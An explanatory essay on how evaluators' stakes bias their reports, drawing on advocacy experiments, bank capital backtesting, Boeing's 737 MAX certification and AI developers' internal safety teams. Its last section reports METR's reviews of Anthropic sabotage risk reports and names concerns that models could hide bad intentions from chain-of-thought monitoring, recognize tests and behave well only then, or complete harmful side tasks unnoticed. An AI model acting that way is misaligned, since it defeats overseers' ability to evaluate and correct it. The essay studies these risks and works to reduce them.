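|---|---|---|
| How the agents were paid | $9.8 million | $17.6 million |
| How well the agents knew their clients | $11.3 million | $16.5 million |

In the pay experiment, some agents received a flat $9, some shared in their client's gains, and some could hope for further business from the client. These differences had no detectable effect on the private valuations. Even agents on a flat fee gave valuations that favoured their clients, although they gained nothing by it and could lose the $3.

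In the relationship experiment, agents who never met their clients favoured them by $1.4 million on average, and those who did meet them by $3.5 million. With only 56 agents, that difference could be due to chance.

The agents knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated how much. In the pay experiment, buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their valuations by about $130,000 on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure. In the relationship experiment, 57 percent of agents bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of that figure, but only 25 percent were.

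Practising professionals show a similar bias when they believe the work is real. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain sex offenders were. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered the experts free training in two standard checklists, then invited them back to score case files at $100 each. A lawyer met each expert for about 15 minutes and claimed to represent either the prosecution or the defence. All the experts scored the same offenders, and only four guessed that the job wasn't real.

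Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. On a checklist of psychopathic traits, the average difference was about three points. When the researchers paired each prosecution expert with each defence expert, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher in 29 percent of pairs. Ordinary disagreement would produce such a gap in fewer than 3 percent.

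Records from real trials can't establish this as clearly. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* explains that such records show experts favouring one side but not why. Lawyers might hire experts who already agree with them. Murrie and colleagues ruled this out by assigning the experts to sides themselves.

The researchers did not pay the experts for accuracy, so some may have been knowingly helping their client. But when the researchers later showed them how their scores compared, the experts typically thought other kinds of expert were at risk of bias. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones. Murrie stresses in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not every expert leaned towards the side that had hired them.

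### What payment can correct

A scoring rule gives a team a reason to report what it believes, but doesn't correct a distorted belief. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but the team has persuaded itself that it is 0.15. Under the quadratic rule with k at $1 million, the team reports 0.15 and loses $22,500 on average, the same as if it had believed 0.3 and lied. The team doesn't foresee this loss, so it isn't deterred. A reviewer who looks for lies won't find any, and offsetting the team's monetary stake in a release doesn't change a belief it has already formed.

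Paying for accuracy can still help if it makes the team examine the evidence more critically, or if the team learns from repeated losses that its judgement is inaccurate. Learning from losses requires many results. Suppose the team gives ten models a 0.15 probability of danger each, and three prove dangerous. If 0.15 were correct for every model, three or more would still prove dangerous about 18 percent of the time, so the team can easily blame bad luck.

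The experiments by Moore and colleagues show that a small payment for accuracy can leave a large bias in place. They don't show whether the payment reduced the bias, because every agent was offered the $3. The agents also valued only one company, so they had no chance to learn from their mistakes. Larger payments with regular feedback might reduce the bias more.

The accuracy bonuses in Gujarat don't settle the question either, because they may have discouraged deliberate lies without changing anyone's beliefs.

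Letting evaluators bet on their own judgement doesn't reliably reveal who is biased. In the pay experiment, agents could choose to earn $6 instead of $3 if they came within $1.5 million of the professors' valuation. Those who took the bet were no more accurate than those who declined it.

### Changing how the team forms its belief

A principal can reduce bias by having the team choose its test, its scoring method and the result that counts as dangerous before it sees any data. Suppose there are four reasonable ways to score a test, and each would wrongly clear a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. A team that tries all four and settles on the most reassuring would clear such a model 59 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent if it had chosen one in advance, and may sincerely believe that it chose the best method.

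Forensic experts seem to use this kind of freedom. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* summarizes a survey of 109 experts who use the Static-99R, a checklist for predicting whether sex offenders will commit further crimes. Experts can choose which group to compare an offender with when they convert a score into a reoffending rate. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour practices that convey the lowest risk. The survey did not test whether fixing the comparison group in advance would remove the bias.

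Murrie and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that standardization reduces bias. Their experts showed less bias on the Static-99R than on the checklist of psychopathic traits, which leaves more to judgement. But even on the Static-99R, the prosecution expert's score was higher than the defence expert's by more than two standard errors in 18 to 20 percent of pairs.

A fixed test can also miss a danger that nobody foresaw. The principal should therefore let the team add tests later, as long as it reports the results of every test it planned.

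Another remedy is to hide which product the evaluator is judging. A developer could remove the names from records of several models' behaviour, including older and competitors' models, and ask staff to score them without knowing which one was awaiting release. The forensic experiment gives a reason to expect this to work, since experts scored the same files differently depending on who they believed had hired them. But none of these experiments tested blinding directly. Blinding is also hard to apply to the people who attack the model, because they usually know which model they are working on and may recognize its style anyway.

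Asking evaluators to consider the opposite conclusion has had disappointing results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an allegation of child sexual abuse was credible. Each participant was told they had been hired by the defence, the alleged victim's lawyers or the court. About half had to list the evidence in a table, mark whether each item fitted each of three explanations, and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it. The others followed the standard German procedure, which also requires experts to consider alternatives, but less systematically.

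Participants working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim, by 0.19 on a scale from −1 to 1. The table did not significantly reduce this difference. The hiring party had no significant effect on the credibility ratings, so they contained little bias for the table to correct. Otzipka and Volbert also review earlier experiments by Sauerland and others, in which neither a request to consider both sides nor a set of alternative scenarios reduced the bias. Arbiyah and others found a very small benefit, and only after combining data from two experiments.

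These studies asked one person to weigh both sides. A principal could instead assign a second person to argue the opposite case, and use one person's bias to balance the other's. The private valuations in Moore and colleagues' experiments illustrate how this could work. The midpoint between the two groups of agents was $13.7 million in the pay experiment and $13.9 million in the relationship experiment, both close to the professors' valuation of $14 million. Moore and colleagues didn't set out to test this, and two biases won't always be equally strong. Individual valuations also varied by several million dollars within each group, so the midpoint for a single pair of agents could have been far from the professors' figure.

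Someone given the role of arguing against a release is useful only if that role outweighs their other loyalties. An engineer who takes the role for one afternoon, but otherwise depends on a manager who wants the release, has good reason to argue weakly.

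## Banks and aircraft makers that assess their own risks

Banking and aviation regulators have relied on firms' own staff to assess risks for decades. A large bank estimates how much it could lose, and the regulator uses the estimate to decide how much the bank must hold in reserve. An aircraft maker's engineers check their employer's designs on the regulator's behalf. In both industries, the firm gains from a favourable assessment and faces penalties for a false one.

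### How a bank's estimates set its capital

A bank's capital is the funding that comes from its shareholders rather than from depositors and lenders. It absorbs losses, so regulators require more of it from banks that take more risk. Banks usually prefer to hold less, because raising money from shareholders is expensive and a lower requirement lets them lend more with the same capital.

The Basel Committee, a group of national bank supervisors, writes the international standards. Its 1988 rules sorted loans into a few broad categories, each with a fixed capital requirement. A loan to a risky company needed as much capital as a loan to a sound one but paid more interest, so the rules encouraged banks to lend to the risky company. The committee later let banks use their own risk models, first for trading and then, from 2007, for loans. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997) expected the change in the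 trading rules to bring capital requirements closer to banks' true risks.

For trading, the bank reports its value at risk, which is the loss it expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Suppose the honest figure is $10 million. The original rules multiply this by the square root of ten to cover a ten-day period, then by at least three, so the bank needs about $95 million of capital. If it reports $8 million, it needs $76 million and can use the other $19 million elsewhere. The bank can lower its figure without inventing a number, because it chooses how to estimate the volatility of prices and how closely they move together.

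These sums matter to banks. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) calculated in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* that the trading requirement averaged about $1.7 billion per bank in their sample in 2008, roughly half of what the banks paid in dividends.

### The Basel backtest

A regulator can soon check a bank's risk estimates against its trading losses, so it can tie the bank's capital requirement to its record. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996) sets out the terms. Every quarter, the bank counts the days on which it lost more than it had estimated over the past year, or about 250 trading days. A bank with accurate estimates should have two or three of these "exceptions". If it has five or more, the multiplier used to set its capital requirement rises above three.

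The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee, publishes the current version. That version applies the multiplier to a different measure of loss, so the lower multipliers don't mean that banks need half as much capital. The largest penalty is still a one-third increase.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
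| 5 | Yellow (now amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 1.76 |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.83 |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 1.88 |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 2.00 |

The committee used zones because no single cutoff works well. An accurate model has five or more exceptions in 10.8 percent of years, while a model whose estimates cover only 98 percent of days, and so fails twice as often as it should, stays in the green zone 43.9 percent of the time. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound to avoid the increase, for instance by arguing that markets moved in a way no reasonable model would have predicted. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in very rare cases.

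The committee chose the increases to bring the capital of a bank with inaccurate risk estimates roughly back to the proper level. But an increase applies only in years when the exceptions show up. The next table uses the committee's probabilities to show how underreporting changes a bank's average requirement under the 1996 multipliers. It assumes that daily results are independent and normally distributed, and that the supervisor always applies the listed increase.

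| Days the estimate really covers | Reported figure compared with the honest one | Chance of staying in the green zone | Average multiplier | Average capital compared with an honest bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100% | 89% | 3.05 | 100% |
| 98% | 88% | 44% | 3.32 | 96% |
| 97% | 81% | 13% | 3.63 | 96% |
| 95% | 71% | 0.5% | 3.94 | 91% |

Underreporting saves capital in every row, even after the penalties. It saves the most in the last row, because a bank that is already almost certain to be in the red zone loses nothing more by lowering its estimate again. Under these assumptions, the multipliers therefore don't make honesty the bank's best choice. The supervisor's power to investigate the bank and forbid it to use its model may do so.

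That power depends on the supervisor's judgement. A contributor to a *Panel Discussion* on the 1996 rules complained that the consequences of failing the test were vague and left largely to the authorities. He also questioned treating 250 trading days as 250 independent experiments. Exceptions tend to cluster when markets are turbulent, which makes it harder for the supervisor to disprove a bank's claim of bad luck.

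A bank's fee income can also disguise a poor risk estimate. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision warned that including fees in the daily result could hide trading losses, and that trades made during the day could create exceptions unrelated to the model. It urged banks to run the test both on their actual results and on what they would have earned if they had left the previous evening's positions unchanged.

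### Letting the bank name its own limit

In the 1990s, economists at the US Federal Reserve proposed a simpler contract that didn't require the regulator to approve a model. *The Pre-Commitment Approach* (Kupiec and O'Brien, 1997) describes a contract in which a bank decides how much capital to set aside for trading losses and pays a known penalty if it loses more. The Federal Reserve Board had already described the idea in the Federal Register (1995).

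A simple version shows why this could produce an honest figure. Suppose each dollar of capital costs the bank 2 cents a quarter, and the regulator fines it $2 for every dollar of loss beyond its commitment. Committing one more dollar always costs 2 cents, and it saves $2 if the loss exceeds the commitment, so the bank keeps raising the commitment until the chance of exceeding it is 1 percent. The commitment then equals the loss that the bank expects to exceed in one quarter out of 100, which is what the regulator wanted to know. The fine works as a scoring rule for that number, and the bank can honestly lower the commitment by taking less risk.

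To choose the fine, the regulator has to know the bank's cost of capital. If the bank is short of capital and each dollar costs it 6 cents, it will choose a commitment that its losses have a 3 percent chance of exceeding. With normally distributed losses, that commitment is 19 percent too low. A regulator that sets one fine for all banks will get the worst estimates from the banks that are shortest of capital.

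A bank near failure is a harder problem because its owners have limited liability. Suppose its true figure is $100 million, but any loss above $40 million would bankrupt it. Its owners will never pay a fine on a larger loss, so they gain nothing by committing more than $40 million. Deposit insurance makes this worse if the government charges every bank the same price, as in Kupiec and O'Brien's model. Insured depositors have little reason to demand higher interest from a risky bank, so the owners can take risks with depositors' money. The regulator could fine banks for smaller losses, but that would take money from a weak bank just after a loss.

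Prescott (1997), in *The Pre-Commitment Approach in a Model of Regulatory Banking Capital*, treats the pre-commitment proposal as a menu of contracts from which banks choose. He works out the best schedule of fines and finds that the proposed schedules are inefficient and might require very high fines.

Ten banks tried the approach in a pilot run by the New York Clearing House, an association of banks. According to American Banker's *Precommitment System For Market-Risk Capital Said to Succeed*, none exceeded its commitment in the first quarter. Jill Considine, the association's president, said the banks had been cautious because they didn't want their peers or their main regulator to know that they had gone through their capital. This suggests that concern for reputation can partly replace a fine, at least for banks that aren't desperate. But the first-quarter result is weak evidence that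 the commitments were accurate. If each commitment had been enough to cover losses in only 95 percent of quarters, there would still have been a 60 percent chance that all ten banks passed, assuming that their losses were independent.

Considine (1998) later argued that a single standard approach became less suitable as banks grew more complex. Regulators nevertheless kept the backtest and did not adopt pre-commitment.

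### What trading losses show

Begley and colleagues collected the reported estimates and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks from the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013, giving 497 observations that each covered one bank in one quarter. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly below the 0.63 that an accurate 99 percent estimate would produce, so they look honest on that average alone.

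However, exceptions were far more common during the financial crisis. They averaged 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. Models produce more exceptions when markets become more volatile, which explains some of the increase. To separate this effect from that of banks' incentives, Begley and colleagues compared banks within the same quarter and each bank with its own usual record. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter, more than twice the average.

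A riskier bank should report a larger possible loss, but its actual losses should still exceed that estimate on only one day in 100. Extra risk-taking by weak banks therefore can't fully explain the result. These banks were also underreporting their risk, or their models were getting worse when capital was scarce.

The backtest's zones help somewhat in choosing between these explanations. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, which would put it in the yellow zone and bring extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank that has just entered the yellow zone already faces many of those consequences. Banks just inside the yellow zone had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it, and the link between low capital and exceptions was stronger among them too. A bank's modelling skill is unlikely to worsen sharply between the fourth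 exception and the fifth. Still, the sample has few banks and most of its exceptions come from one crisis, so bad models probably account for part of the pattern.

Begley and colleagues also found a likely way that banks understate their risk. Reported risk estimates normally rise after markets have been volatile, but they rose less when the bank was short of capital. This effect was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when regulators most need accurate estimates and new capital is most expensive.

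### What loans show

For each loan, a bank estimates the probability that the borrower will default within a year. A lower estimate means a lower capital requirement. The regulator has to wait longer than it does with trading to find out whether an estimate was accurate, but an unusual feature of the German reform made it possible to study how banks responded.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records from 1,603 German banks, 45 of which adopted the new approach. Those 45 moved their loans to it gradually because the supervisor had to approve each group of models first. For several years, therefore, a bank's own estimates determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not for others, though it made estimates for both.

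| Loans of the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate determines capital | Estimate doesn't determine capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, lowest and highest year | 2.1% to 3.0% | 1.9% to 2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The loans with the lower estimates defaulted more often. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76 percent.

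The two groups of loans could have differed in other ways, so Behn and colleagues also compared banks' estimates for the same company in the same year, when one bank's estimate affected its capital requirement and another's did not. The estimates that affected requirements were 22 to 29 percent lower, which reduces the requirement for a typical borrower by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. The gap was larger at banks with less capital. Requirements also matched actual losses less closely under the version of the rules that gave banks more discretion.

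The interest rates suggest that the banks knew more than they reported, since they charged more for the loans that they rated as safer. But Behn and colleagues could calculate interest rates for only a fraction of the loans, and they don't claim to have found fraud. Banks didn't lower their estimates for existing borrowers when the new rules began to apply, and the errors were worst on loans granted after the reform. In 2010, estimates for loans made in the year after the reform missed the actual default rate by about 1 percentage point more than estimates for loans made in the year before. This could have happened without anyone entering a false number. Loan officers may have stopped recording unfavourable impressions that a model would turn into a higher capital requirement, or banks may have sought out borrowers whose risk the models happened to underestimate.

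This happened even though supervisors had examined every model before approving it and banks had to validate their models each year. Approval can establish that a model worked on past loans, but people may enter a different kind of information once money depends on the result.

In the United States, regulators can compare different banks' risk estimates for the same syndicated loan, which is a loan shared by a group of banks. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, studied 14,870 syndicated loans to 7,569 borrowers between 2010 and 2013, with estimates from 15 banks. Banks with less capital systematically reported lower risk than other banks in the same group. Their estimates of the probability of default differed by as much as 1 percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted amount, which is used to set capital requirements,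 by 33 percent.

The exact size is uncertain, since slides for a talk with the same title put the possible reduction at up to 20 percent. In the published version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, Plosser and Santos (2018) found a bias in the same direction and report that it was greater for large, risky and opaque loans. The bias persisted when they compared each bank with itself over time, so habitual optimism at some banks doesn't fully explain it. The estimates of banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates those banks charged.

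Plosser and Santos point out that if a regulator penalized any bank whose estimate was well below the others', each bank might report what it expects the others to report. The problem would be worse if every bank in the group were short of capital at once. Paying two test teams for agreeing with each other has the same weakness.

The later Basel III rules instead restrict banks' modelling choices and limit how far a model can reduce the capital requirement. Like a cap on what an internal team may approve, such a limit makes less use of what the firm knows but bounds the harm a bad report can do.

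### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft's design before airlines can use it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it authorizes some of the manufacturer's employees to check and approve designs on its behalf. Before 2009, the FAA itself appointed the Boeing engineers who did this. It then moved to Organization Designation Authorization, under which Boeing selected and managed them. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role while the company was developing the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had a few dozen staff.

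The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in all. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not regain control. The FAA had delegated much of the approval work on MCAS to Boeing.

Boeing had a stake in how the FAA classified MCAS. A major new system might have required pilots to train in a simulator, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if simulator training was required. In its final report of September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found that Boeing employees had decided in 2013 to describe MCAS to outsiders as part of an existing system. According to the minutes of their meeting, calling it new could mean more certification work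 and training. A Boeing engineer who represented the FAA agreed to the plan.

The committee also found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

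These employees answered to the FAA for their findings and to Boeing for their pay and promotion. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these employees, which the committee published, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a decision.

In January 2021 Boeing admitted in a settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. They had not told the FAA staff who set training requirements that the system could operate at low speeds, and the manuals for airline pilots left MCAS out. Boeing agreed to pay over $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines and $243.6 million of it a fine. Prosecutors charged only one of the two pilots, and a jury acquitted him.

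### The 2020 law and its results

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but changed the position of the people who do the work:

- The FAA must approve each employee whom a manufacturer chooses to represent it.
- Supervisors who interfere with these employees face civil penalties, and the employees can speak to the FAA directly.
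- Manufacturers must give the FAA detailed information about systems that are critical to safety.
- The FAA can't delegate the approval of a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond.

The first two rules are meant to reduce the manufacturer's influence over the employees, but it still pays them. The last two address what went wrong with MCAS.

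The law also required an independent panel to review the system, and the panel published its report in February 2024. It found that Boeing had reorganized the management of the FAA's representatives, which left fewer opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings. The panel also described a disconnect between what Boeing's senior managers said about safety and what other employees experienced.

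A month earlier, a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not replaced four bolts. The fault was in production, not design, but it led the FAA to look more closely at the company. In October 2024 the Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that the FAA's methods for finding and resolving production problems at Boeing were ineffective.

In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for many violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The FAA said a Boeing employee had pressed one of its representatives to approve a 737 MAX so that the company could deliver it on schedule, although the representative had found that the aircraft did not meet the standards. The new rule against interference was one the FAA could enforce, but the fine it proposed for all the violations together was far less than the price of one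 aircraft.

Later that month the FAA let Boeing resume some final inspections of individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. It had withdrawn Boeing's authority to do this for the 737 MAX in 2019 and the 787 in 2022. Boeing and the FAA were to issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks. This lets the FAA compare Boeing's inspections with its own on aircraft from the same factory, similar to the comparison that repeat pollution readings made possible in Gujarat.

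### How soon the truth arrives

A trading estimate is first tested the next day, and about 250 times in a year. If it covers only 97 percent of days, the backtest moves the bank out of the green zone in 87 percent of years. Banks still underreported, because a bank that needs capital this quarter may be willing to hold more next year, when it expects to be stronger or hopes to have escaped notice. Even a quick test therefore has to produce results soon enough relative to when the bank gains from a false report.

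Loans provide much less information. A bank that estimates a 1.8 percent default rate on 1,000 loans expects 18 defaults in a year. If the true rate is 2.5 percent, it should expect 25, but an honest bank with a true rate of 1.8 percent would still see 25 or more in about 7 percent of years. Recessions cause many borrowers to default together, so a real bank could see such a number more often and blame the economy.

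The MAX had been certified for 19 months before its first crash. The FAA then estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more over the life of the fleet, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. That rate would be intolerable in modern aviation, yet if the risk were constant over 45 years, 72 percent of years would pass without a crash. An absence of crashes is therefore weak evidence that the engineers' report was honest, and a crash that reveals a problem with the report may kill everyone on board.

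The crashes eventually cost Boeing more than $20 billion, far more than any saving on pilot training, so the company as a whole had a strong reason to want an accurate assessment. But the employees who made the decisions were working to a schedule and a cost target years before the first crash. The simulator test had already revealed the danger in 2012. The FAA could have learned of it in time, without a larger fine or a faster backtest, if it had seen the test result or heard about it from someone who could safely report it.

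## Internal evaluation teams at AI developers

Boeing's engineers assessed the 737 MAX on behalf of a regulator that could refuse to certify it. But an AI developer's internal team reports to the developer's managers, who in the United States can release a model without a regulator's approval. Those managers usually gain from a release too, so both the people who request the assessment and the people who carry it out have a conflict of interest.

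### Who tests, who reviews and who decides

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework that lists the capabilities they consider dangerous and the safeguards these would require. At all three, employees run most of the tests and write up the results. The table shows who handles the results next, according to the companies' 2025 frameworks.

| Developer | Who reviews the findings inside the company | Who decides |
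|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A Stress-Testing Team, which writes its own critique | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | The councils, which approve the response to a dangerous capability |

Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework has centred on regular risk reports, in which the company presents its argument about how much danger its models pose. It removes some passages before publication. In its report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that the Stress-Testing Team and other technical employees can read the removed text, and that some outside reviewers will be able to as well. It says it will ask all these reviewers whether the cuts are appropriate.

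Some people with less to gain can intervene. OpenAI's board can reverse a release decision. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. The trust may also request an outside review of a risk report, but the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it hadn't done so for the August 2026 report.

The frameworks do not specify how the companies pay their evaluators or whether anyone's bonus depends on a launch. But shares are a large part of pay at all three companies, and they create a stake even without a bonus. An engineer with $5 million in shares gains $100,000, the stake in the running example, if a release raises the company's value by 2 percent. A Google DeepMind engineer holds shares in Alphabet, a much larger and more varied business. If the release raises Alphabet's value by only 0.2 percent, the same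 holding gains $10,000. Shares are less harmful than a flat bonus because they also lose value after an accident, but only if the engineer still holds them then.

Shares can also discourage criticism. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to promise not to criticize the company. It dropped this condition after the documents became public.

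Most of what is known about testing deadlines comes from the press. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had begun giving its testers days to do work that had previously taken months.

### When management also wants the release

A principal pays for an accurate report because the report might change its decision. This is less true of a manager who wants the release anyway. Suppose again that releasing a dangerous model costs $40 million and holding back a safe one costs $10 million. Management bears these losses but also receives a fixed gain from any release, such as new investment. It then releases the model whenever

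40p − gain < 10(1 − p)

with the gain in millions of dollars. Without the gain, its threshold is the usual 0.2. With a gain of $15 million, the threshold is 0.5.

The tests that move the team's belief from 0.16 to either 0.02 or 0.3 were worth $2.5 million to the original principal. The table shows their value to management, first if management makes the decision itself and then if a board sees the results and holds back any model at or above 0.2.

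| Management's gain from a release | Management's own threshold | Value of the tests if management decides | Value of the tests if the board decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0.20 | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| $2 million | 0.24 | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| $5 million | 0.30 | $0 | $0 |
| $15 million | 0.50 | $0 | −$5 million |

In the last row, management would release the model after either result, so the tests are worth nothing to it when it decides alone. When the board decides, management would pay up to $5 million to avoid the tests, because half the time they lead to a hold that costs management $10 million.

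A manager in this position can weaken an evaluation without asking anyone to lie, by setting an early deadline, assigning too few staff or approving only the tests that previous models passed. If she also runs the scheme that pays the team for accuracy, she can decide which incidents count and who earns the reward for a hold. The contracts described earlier therefore work inside a developer only if someone less eager for the release, such as a board committee, controls the testing budget and the payments.

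However, management's gain can change. A scandal or the threat of a lawsuit can make a careless release very expensive, which makes an honest report valuable to managers too.

### Three reviews of Anthropic's judgement

The best public evidence about the quality of internal judgements comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic gave it drafts, unpublished evidence and answers to questions, and METR published its assessments.

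The first case concerned sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed very little risk of sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but said that Anthropic might be overconfident in some of its conclusions about how the models behaved and how reliably it could monitor them.

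Anthropic relied partly on the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out before they answer. It argued that a model with bad intentions would probably reveal them there. METR replied that a model might learn to hide such intentions without reasoning about them in writing, or learn to recognize tests and behave well only during them.

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Between the two versions, Anthropic revised its report and explained some points in conversation. Some of the final issues were new, so this exchange resolved more of the original issues than the drop in the totals suggests.

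METR uncovered a factual error by questioning Anthropic about its training. Penalizing a model for writing down bad intentions can teach it to conceal them, so METR asked how much such pressure Anthropic had applied. Anthropic first said the amount was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been, and rewrote parts of its report. A reviewer who had read only the finished document would have had no reason to doubt the first answer.

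METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. By the time it published, it had managed to interview only one, whose account matched the answers.

The second assessment, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared in March 2026 and covered a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed with the report's conclusion, that the risk was very low but not negligible. It objected that Opus 4.6 could probably recognize many of the artificial test scenarios. It also thought that Anthropic had little evidence about the limits of the model's abilities. After Anthropic revised its report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones.

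The third covered the danger that a model could carry out scientific research without people. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May 2026, agreed that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe by this route, but said Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only that evidence.

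| Review | METR's view of Anthropic's conclusion | Main weakness | Issues METR removed after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025, sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | Models might hide bad intentions or recognize tests | Total fell from 6 significant and 17 minor to 3 and 9 |
| March 2026, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed | Recognizable tests and little evidence about the model's limits | 2 significant, 6 minor |
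| May 2026, automated research by Opus 4.6 | Agreed, with the help of other evidence | Reliance on a staff survey | 1 significant, 1 minor |

METR's agreement in 2026 depended partly on events after the release. In March it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. In May it cited months of use and its own tests. When Anthropic's managers approved the release, they couldn't have known how it would go, so these reviews support their conclusion more than the way they reached it.

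Some of the errors that came to light made the models look safer, and others made them look more dangerous. Anthropic told METR that its experiments with SHADE-Arena, a test of whether a model can complete a harmful side task unnoticed, had flaws, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of this than reported. The mistake about training pressure and the errors in the staff survey made the risk look lower. These errors are too few to show a consistent bias.

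Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 review, so readers might never have seen a hostile one. But METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it had never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let a developer remove only sensitive details.

### Asking the staff, and asking the models

Opus 4.6 scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, so those tests couldn't show how much more it could do. Anthropic therefore had to rely on a survey, which asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. A yes would have suggested that the model belonged in ASL-4, a category for which Anthropic's rules required stricter safeguards.

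At first, three employees said this was likely and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and later wrote that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It also reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) counted this as a significant issue in its original review of the report, and dropped it from the updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the text.

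Following up on just the alarming answers can only make a survey's results more reassuring. Suppose one employee in five misreads the question, whatever they answer. Contacting the five who gave alarming answers may correct one mistake, but about two would remain unchecked among the eleven who gave reassuring answers. METR also thought employees might feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

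The survey's most reassuring option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 percent would have produced the same result as sixteen who put it at 1 percent. A principal with a release threshold of 20 percent can't use such an answer, however honest it is. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting people write any number.

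METR's other objections were to the survey's wording and its very small sample of 16 people. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, its first line said that Anthropic would use the answers to rule that category in or out, and one table asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought these phrases could lead employees to understate the model's abilities. As for the sample, even if Anthropic had picked the 16 people at random and all of them had said no, up to about 17 percent of its staff could still have disagreed, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

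METR also doubts that people can judge how much AI helps them. In its 2025 experiment, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The survey's wording encouraged employees to make the opposite error and underestimate AI's help, and nobody knows how far the two errors cancel out.

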